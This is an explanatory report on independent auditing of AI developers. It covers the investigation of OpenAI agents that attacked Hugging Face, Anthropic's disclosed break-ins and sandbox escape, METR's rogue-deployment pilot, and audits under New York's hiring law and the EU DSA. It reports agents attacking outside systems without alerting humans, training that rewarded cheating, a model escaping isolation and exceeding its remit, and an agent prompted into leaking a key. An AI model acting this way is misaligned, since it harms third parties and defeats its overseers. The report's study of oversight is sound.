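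The report does give readers ways to judge the effect of the cuts. According to a redaction statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators mark individual cuts, including one on how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Readers have to trust the investigators about how important the missing material is, but OpenAI would have had more reason to play it down if it had made that judgment alone. Some of the published findings embarrass OpenAI, and the company supplied more data after the investigators showed that its first selection was incomplete.

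"In any sense" therefore goes too far, because the investigators reached their own conclusions about the agents but had much less say over which questions to ask. OpenAI set the dates, which included July 8 but not June 27, and the agreement ruled out any judgement of the company's safeguards, investigation or repairs. These restrictions probably limited the review's value for public accountability more than the redactions did.

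### What a full root-cause investigation would need

On July 28, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. It wants each investigation to work out what "motives" drove the agents and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigation, or at least review it.

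The August investigation covered the first half of this. It established which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid anything. Wijk and colleagues list three topics from the July proposal that they left out:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
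- how the behavior arose in training, and how to correct it

Investigators can't answer the second question from transcripts alone. The transcripts show that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. They can't show what the same agent would have done if its task had been solvable, or if no other agent had urged it on. To find out, investigators would have to run the model again under changed conditions, which they couldn't do while OpenAI withheld access to it. Withholding access was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but supervised runs on an isolated system might have allowed the experiments while preserving most of the protection.

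OpenAI did some of this work itself. It reports that agents were far less likely to attack outside systems, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. It doesn't say which model it tested. It also reviewed old training runs and found that the research model's training had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common over part of the training.

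This root cause is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but no outsider has publicly checked it, because training was outside the scope of the August investigation. Checking it would require training records, logs of similar incidents, a way to run the model, and much more than six days.

### Anthropic's disclosure

At the end of July, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organizations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. It had previously described an escape in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way onto the wider internet.

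*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official who said both companies had informed the EU before disclosing the incidents publicly. If so, the AI Office learned of Anthropic's incidents from the company itself. It later judged both companies' documents insufficient.

To judge Anthropic's disclosure as closely as OpenAI's, outsiders would need a similar timeline showing when the three break-ins happened, when staff first saw signs of them, and when the victims found out. They would also need records from the three organizations to compare with Anthropic's, and a test like the one METR and Redwood used to check whether the company's transcripts were complete.

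That other companies haven't reported similar incidents is weak evidence that their models behaved better. In July, KQED named Meta among the developers that hadn't disclosed a similar incident, and cautioned that this didn't mean none had happened. By September, Meta had disclosed that its agents had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

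## Who should audit AI developers, and what must they be allowed to see?

When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which weeks they could ask about, and Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises. They had to negotiate these terms after the attack. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information judges a company against stated criteria, on terms the two sides agree beforehand. Brundage and colleagues set out a procedure for such audits in January 2026. They wrote that no audits yet fully met their definition, but counted a few recent reviews as early examples.

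### An audit from start to finish

Suppose Larch, the invented chatbot company, has repaired its filter. It now claims that fewer than 0.5% of its chatbot's replies to people at risk of suicide are unsafe, and that it tests every model for such unsafe replies before release. It hires an auditor to check both claims.

The contract specifies which claims, which versions of the chatbot and which months the audit covers. If the auditor leaves something out, such as a model that only Larch's staff use, the final report has to list the omission and the reason for it. Companies have an interest in a narrow scope, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen it when they find something worrying.

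Larch's 0.5% threshold is one criterion, and others come from the law and industry practice. No detailed set of criteria for frontier AI is generally accepted yet, so an auditor has to write some of them. The auditor should record the questions, the measurements and the pass mark before running any test. Otherwise either side could change the pass mark after seeing the results.

The auditor then asks for access to the chatbot with its filter on and off, the logs of earlier tests, the records of release decisions and the reports of past incidents. Larch can require the auditor to read the most sensitive files at Larch's offices, or it can show different files to different members of the audit team. If Larch refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

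The auditor writes new conversations for the tests. Many of them are long, because Larch's filter has failed on long conversations before. Larch has to promise not to look at the new conversations, keep them or train on them. The auditor also reruns some of Larch's own tests to check the results it reported, and confirms that the chatbot under test is the one customers use.

Interviews can reveal problems that documents don't. If Larch's policy gives the safety team two weeks to examine each model, but four members separately say they usually get two days, the auditor has found a problem that no test of the chatbot would show.

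Larch sees a draft and can correct errors of fact. It might point out that the auditor counted a crisis-line message as an unsafe reply, or produce a record the auditor thought was missing. It can't demand a more favorable verdict. The final record includes Larch's objections and the auditor's answers, and an arbitrator can settle any disputes the two sides can't resolve.

The auditor might conclude that the chatbot gave 15 unsafe replies in 6,000 new conversations, or 0.25% (range 0.1% to 0.4%), so Larch's first claim holds. But Larch released two of that year's eleven models before testing was complete, so its second claim is false. Larch's board receives the full report, with the reasoning and recommended repairs. The public gets a summary of the scope, conclusions and level of confidence, and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

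The finding about the chatbot expires if Larch materially changes the model or the filter. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's management once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave daily changes to automated monitoring. Nobody has settled how big a change should void a finding. If the threshold is too high, Larch could advertise a finding about a product it no longer sells, but lowering it too far could void an audit every week.

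### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test of a model measures what that model can do or how it behaves. An audit of a company also checks how the company makes decisions and whether it has told the truth about all its models, which is why Larch could fail even though its chatbot passed. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models. METR once corrected the impression that it was an auditor, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. It has since moved closer to that role, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of each company as a whole.

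Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about a company. For example, the company's best-known product may be its safest. Tests of OpenAI's public models could have gone well while an unreleased model was attacking Hugging Face. Companies also run the same model with different settings. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and a tester using the ordinary product could not have noticed.

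Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may carry it out as an agent working through many small steps. A company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. A big training run needs a lot of hardware, so unexplained hours in the records of computing use may point to a model the company hasn't mentioned.

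Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They draw on medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors can't tell from the finished product whether it is safe, so they have to oversee how companies design it. They point out that someone can tamper with a model's training data without leaving a visible trace in the model. They also want auditors to study a company's safety culture, as US aviation officials do when they ask employees how seriously their employer takes safety.

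Findings about culture are harder to check than test results. A second team can rerun 6,000 conversations and compare the numbers, but two experienced auditors might interview the same staff and form different impressions. An audit of a company therefore still needs to include model tests and to base its findings about management on records where possible, such as the dates when Larch tested and released each model.

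### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and needs more access, time and money. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Other systems; false statements by the company |
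| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | The company's tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; training data; any decision or employee; internal messages about safety | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Expert deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
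| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

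Relying on samples limits what an AAL-2 audit can find. Suppose a company made 300 release decisions in a year and skipped the safety review in three of them. An auditor who checked 30 decisions at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 189. A sample of 30 is enough to detect a company that often skips its reviews, but it could easily miss a single important skipped review.

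The top two levels aren't yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. Someone can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in a moment, and either act may leave little trace in the files an auditor reads. As models improve, the auditor may also have to consider whether a model is hiding something from its own developer. Showing once that nothing important is missing wouldn't be enough, because the company could change something an hour later.

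Greater access also conflicts with secrecy, because the records that would best show how a company uses its computers also contain its most valuable secrets. Technical tools that might confirm a fact without exposing those secrets don't yet work efficiently at the scale of frontier models. Some cruder methods are available now, including auditors who work permanently inside the company and rewards for employees who reveal hidden projects. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

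Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to auditing. A $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. But a company could pass even an AAL-4 audit by following a weak rule.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried out company-level assessment on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

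The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. The companies also described what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR combined this information with its own tests and public documents to write a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop.

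The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But the companies could remove or anonymize any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report doesn't mention the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

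A company could also withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved some of its information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so conclusions about the companies that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It says this dependence affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It objected to a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide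 robust accountability."

METR reasonably left out a claim it couldn't defend. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to the public, because a regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. One reader commented beneath METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR could reduce this dependence a little by naming the participants at the start, so that any company that left would have to explain why. Fewer companies might then join, which is presumably why METR didn't do it in a pilot. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer rules about what companies must disclose.

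### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Philanthropy provides most of its funding, and it has a small contract from the EU's AI Office. But it relies on free use of the companies' models, which would be expensive to replace.

Philanthropic funding has also drawn criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that published an open letter calling on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction, and some of the same people have held roles at several of the organizations and at AI companies. The chief executive of one, Guidelight, previously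 advised OpenAI and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that such ties had led to attacks on some evaluators.

These connections could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. A donor who fears catastrophe may welcome an alarming result, while a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic may prefer a mild one, and these biases don't necessarily cancel out. Conflict-of-interest rules work best on personal ties. They can, for example, make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and bar lead auditors from owning shares in that company.

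The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as one from METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that the shared research center where it works also hosts some of those employees. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's plan would produce meaningful oversight.

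The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the February risk report, but Anthropic could end the arrangement. Bak-Coleman sees the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as the model for embedded evaluators. Those inspectors work for the regulator, and a plant's owner can't remove them.

Rights to publish vary between reviews. OpenAI could cut non-public facts from the Hugging Face report, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and none of the four companies in the pilot could veto the public report. Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits staff to public information when they comment on an AI company. Staff refer to unreleased models by codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. Companies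 would share little without such rules. But the rules also restrict what the best-informed outsiders can say about a company, so the contract should settle in advance what they can publish.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Among the evaluators, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

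Auditors with small staffs publish their findings late. On November 5, METR published its review of Anthropic's August section on automated research. The review assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, nearly four months earlier. By then METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

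METR's funding has grown quickly, with about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Qualified people are harder to find than funding. Many experts work for AI companies or own shares in them, so strict independence rules further reduce the already small number of candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the work, and letting recent company employees take on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

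The risk of lawsuits could also deter auditors from examining the riskiest developers. A company whose share price fell after a bad audit might sue, and most auditors are far smaller than the companies they would examine. A safe harbor could protect auditors who follow good practice from liability, but it would have to be narrow. Otherwise people harmed by a model might be unable to hold anyone liable, because the developer could use the audit as a defense and the safe harbor would protect the auditor.

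### Auditors' own security

An auditor with several clients holds secrets belonging to each of them, which makes it an attractive target. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server that was reachable from the internet. The server was supposed to require a login, but a software flaw silently disabled it. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its key for accessing a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The models were public, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often cause heavy use and strange errors. It also had no spending limit, since the developer had given it the credits for free.

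In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public viewer for test transcripts made unpublished results accessible in principle, including some sensitive data from models that had been included by mistake. An outside researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or obtained any sensitive data.

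METR treated both incidents as near misses. It hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. Before the March theft, it already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a common security credential. A Type I certificate covers the design of an organization's controls on a particular date, so it could easily miss a researcher's later experiment on a personal server, much as last month's audit of a chatbot would miss a filter added since.

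Tests can also harm other people. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment caused the three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in a separate incident during its own testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. Auditors who run powerful models with the safeguards off need containment at least as good as the developer's. Small organizations will struggle to provide that, which is a good reason to run the most dangerous tests in facilities that several auditors share.

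### Company fees or a common pool

The simplest way to fund audits is to charge the company being audited. Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. Charging fees lets the supply of auditors grow with demand and makes the companies that create the risk pay for checking it.

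An auditor may still go easy on a client to keep its business. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Auditors outside AI often hold that no single client should provide more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm whose only work was auditing six frontier developers at equal prices would exceed both limits, since each would provide about 17% of its fees.

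Letting companies choose their auditors can make approval more likely even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline company. If the company could learn all five auditors' views before hiring one, it would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that would approve. Yet Illinois law lets companies choose their auditors, and under the White House Accord six companies are due to hire their own by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

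A pool would weaken both incentives. Developers would pay a levy into it, and its administrator would assign the auditors. If developers with combined revenue of $50 billion paid 0.05% of it, the pool would collect $25 million a year, enough for ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, with $15 million left for training and shared test facilities. But the administrator would have a lot of power. Developers could lobby it for a friendly auditor or a smaller budget, and auditors might try to please the administrator instead of the companies.

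Insurers could also pay. They lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But some already exclude AI harms from their policies, and an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little reason to study a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to company fees work. A pool that also assigns the auditors looks the most promising, since it addresses who chooses the auditor as well as who pays.

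### Government inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on AI developers for repeat business, and a law can give them a right of entry that no private auditor has. In the United States, their access to frontier models still depends largely on agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

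Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for private evaluators, object that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts, or to keep up with the industry. They also don't want one institution to write the rules, enforce them and do all the checking. The UK institute's size suggests that a government willing to spend enough can at least partly overcome the staffing problem.

Secrecy is a more serious objection if the process is meant to be publicly auditable. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. If officials approve a model against secret criteria, the public has to trust the government as well as the company. A government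 that wants to use the model may also be reluctant to reveal its flaws. Inspectors could keep dangerous test material secret and still publish their criteria, the models they tested and their conclusions.

### Auditing the auditors

An accrediting body would decide who is qualified to audit AI developers, inspect those auditors' work and punish bad audits, but it wouldn't audit developers itself. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of publicly traded companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay its staff more than the government does. Government officials would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To limit the industry's influence, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing businesses.

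Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. California's legislature has advanced a related bill, SB 813, on independent verification organizations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

Accreditation could reward paperwork. Manheim and colleagues call fixed auditing standards for AI "actively harmful" because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. Within about a year of its launch, ChatGPT had gained new underlying models and could read and generate images, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the product did. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. Each revision would also give companies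 a chance to weaken the standards, so the board should publish every change with its reasons, as developers should when they change their safety frameworks.

Financial auditing is supervised, but Brundage and colleagues say it still struggles with conflicts of interest. An accrediting body can't make a developer give an auditor access. A private auditor sees only what its contract allows unless a law requires more, as Illinois's will. The best arrangement would therefore combine private teams to do most of the work, a pool to pay and assign them, a legal right of access, and a public body to check the results.

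The most direct way to check an audit is to have a second team repeat it with the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. But only a few hundred evaluators are available, so each repeat would take people away from a company that nobody has audited yet. An accrediting body could start by repeating a few audits chosen at random. Auditors wouldn't know which ones would be chosen, so they would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

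## What have compulsory public audits achieved in hiring and on social media?

Illinois won't require its first audits of frontier developers until 2028, so the best evidence on compulsory public audits comes from two laws about other technology. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish an assessment of the risks they create, along with an independent auditor's opinion. Both laws have made a lot of new information public, but there is much less evidence that either has reduced the harm it targets.

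### New York's audit for bias

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer's main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), are to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

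The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators customarily treat a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) as a reason to look into possible discrimination. This tool would have reached 0.8 if it had advanced ten more women.

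The four-fifths mark is only a rule of thumb. If the tool had advanced 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but chance could easily produce that gap. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's formulas, argues that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18% for men and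 2% for women, and the ratio is 0.11.

The New York audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The audit's results could have shown no bias in that software.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best-known study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

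The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Some documents were hard to find. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and their replies revealed two audits the search had missed.

The study doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it and decided that the law didn't apply, as 23 of the 26 that replied said. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. For example, it covers software whose score gets 40% of the weight when an interview and a reference get 30% each, but not software whose score gets 45% when an interview gets 55%. Job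 seekers can't see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them.

The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. They could count the audits but didn't know how many the law required. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, it would be 9%.

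The published audits were suspiciously favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but in interviews that *Null Compliance* cites, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that four-fifths threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. The researchers don't know why, and the employer didn't answer them.

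An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the fine for not publishing. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. The published ratios also left out some of the people most at risk. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, since ratios for such small groups are unreliable. The reports omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous applicants.

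### A review of the city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and phoned the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt's company sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency received very few complaints and hadn't tried to find out why.

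The agency had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Because the review covered only companies that had published something, it doesn't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't.

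The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak because a hotline that loses most of its complaints won't produce much evidence. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research the shortage of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had identified.

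The agency's powers are also in dispute. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller thought the agency had that authority but rarely used it. Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes an agency with a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

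### The yearly cycle for large platforms

In Europe, companies have much less say over whether the law covers them. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if more than 45 million people in the EU use it each month, about a tenth of the population. The company then goes through a yearly cycle:

1. It assesses the "systemic" risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and looks at how its recommendation and advertising systems contribute to them. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.
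2. It takes steps to reduce those risks.
3. It pays an independent auditor to judge whether it has met its duties under the DSA. For each duty, the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific changes and a timetable.
4. It writes an audit implementation report on its response to those recommendations.
5. It publishes the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report.

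For example, a video platform might find that its recommendation system steers some teenagers toward videos about extreme dieting, and stop recommending such videos to minors. The auditor might then find that the change doesn't work for teenagers who lied about their age, and give the company six months to fix it. Anyone reading the three documents together should be able to follow the problem from one stage to the next.

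Companies published these reports in late 2024, late 2025 and late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found them long and legalistic. For that reason, their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of the reports and connected it to AI assistants, which can answer questions and cite the original pages.

### What the auditors concluded

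Most platforms failed their audits. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), all 19 reports in the first round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. Of the 23 services in the second round, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX.com had not published their audits with the rest.

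These totals make the platforms look uniformly bad, partly because the 2024 figure counted every report with at least one negative conclusion. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 95% chance of meeting each would fail at least one 92% of the time. The opinions on individual duties are more useful. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that the duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round.

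The negative opinions are still good evidence that auditors will sometimes criticize the companies that pay them. But an auditor that does so can lose the client. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was more critical than other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Changing auditors isn't always suspicious, and some scholars want companies to be required to do it regularly. Publication let outsiders see both FTI's criticism and the change of auditor that followed.

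### Why the reports are hard to compare

The risk assessments are little help in comparing platforms, for example in judging whether TikTok is riskier for children than YouTube. There is no official method for writing them, and of the eight platforms that *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined, only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, took the same approach.

The audits vary too. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms had checked the fairly simple duty to let influencers label their paid posts, and found significant differences in how the auditors documented compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some companies had defined the benchmarks for their own audits. If one platform promises to review reports of illegal content within a day and another within a week, both could pass, though the second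 would have an easier test.

Auditors also struggled to verify what companies told them. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors checked the platforms' transparency practices. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They attribute this to the international standard the auditors used, whose methods come from financial auditing. Under that standard, an auditor inspects documents, interviews managers, watches procedures and repeats some of them to confirm that a control exists and works at that moment. These checks suit a system for approving invoices better than a recommendation system that responds differently to each user.

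TikTok, for example, tells users why it has shown them a video. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which researchers set up accounts that never commented on anything, yet for 34% of the videos TikTok showed them, its explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to create simulated users, such as a 14-year-old who watches sports videos, and record what the platform shows them.

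There is less evidence on redaction. Companies can remove confidential material from the public reports as long as regulators receive the full versions. Google (2025) labelled its audit implementation report a "Non-Confidential Version", so readers know that another version exists but not whether the differences matter. Redaction also weakens the criticism of the auditors a little, because someone who reads only the public version can't always tell a shallow audit from a thorough one whose technical details the company removed.

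### Whether anything changed

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, compared two years of risk reports on elections and public debate and found no substantive change in how companies described or dealt with these risks. A company could have improved its service without improving its report, so this is better evidence about the reports than about the platforms. The share of negative audits also barely changed, from 18 of 19 to 19 of 21, although the second round included some platforms that had never been audited.

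The reports have been useful to officials. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, says the Commission and national regulators spent a year reviewing the first round to identify the most common risks across the EU. However, this does not show that fewer teenagers see harmful videos.

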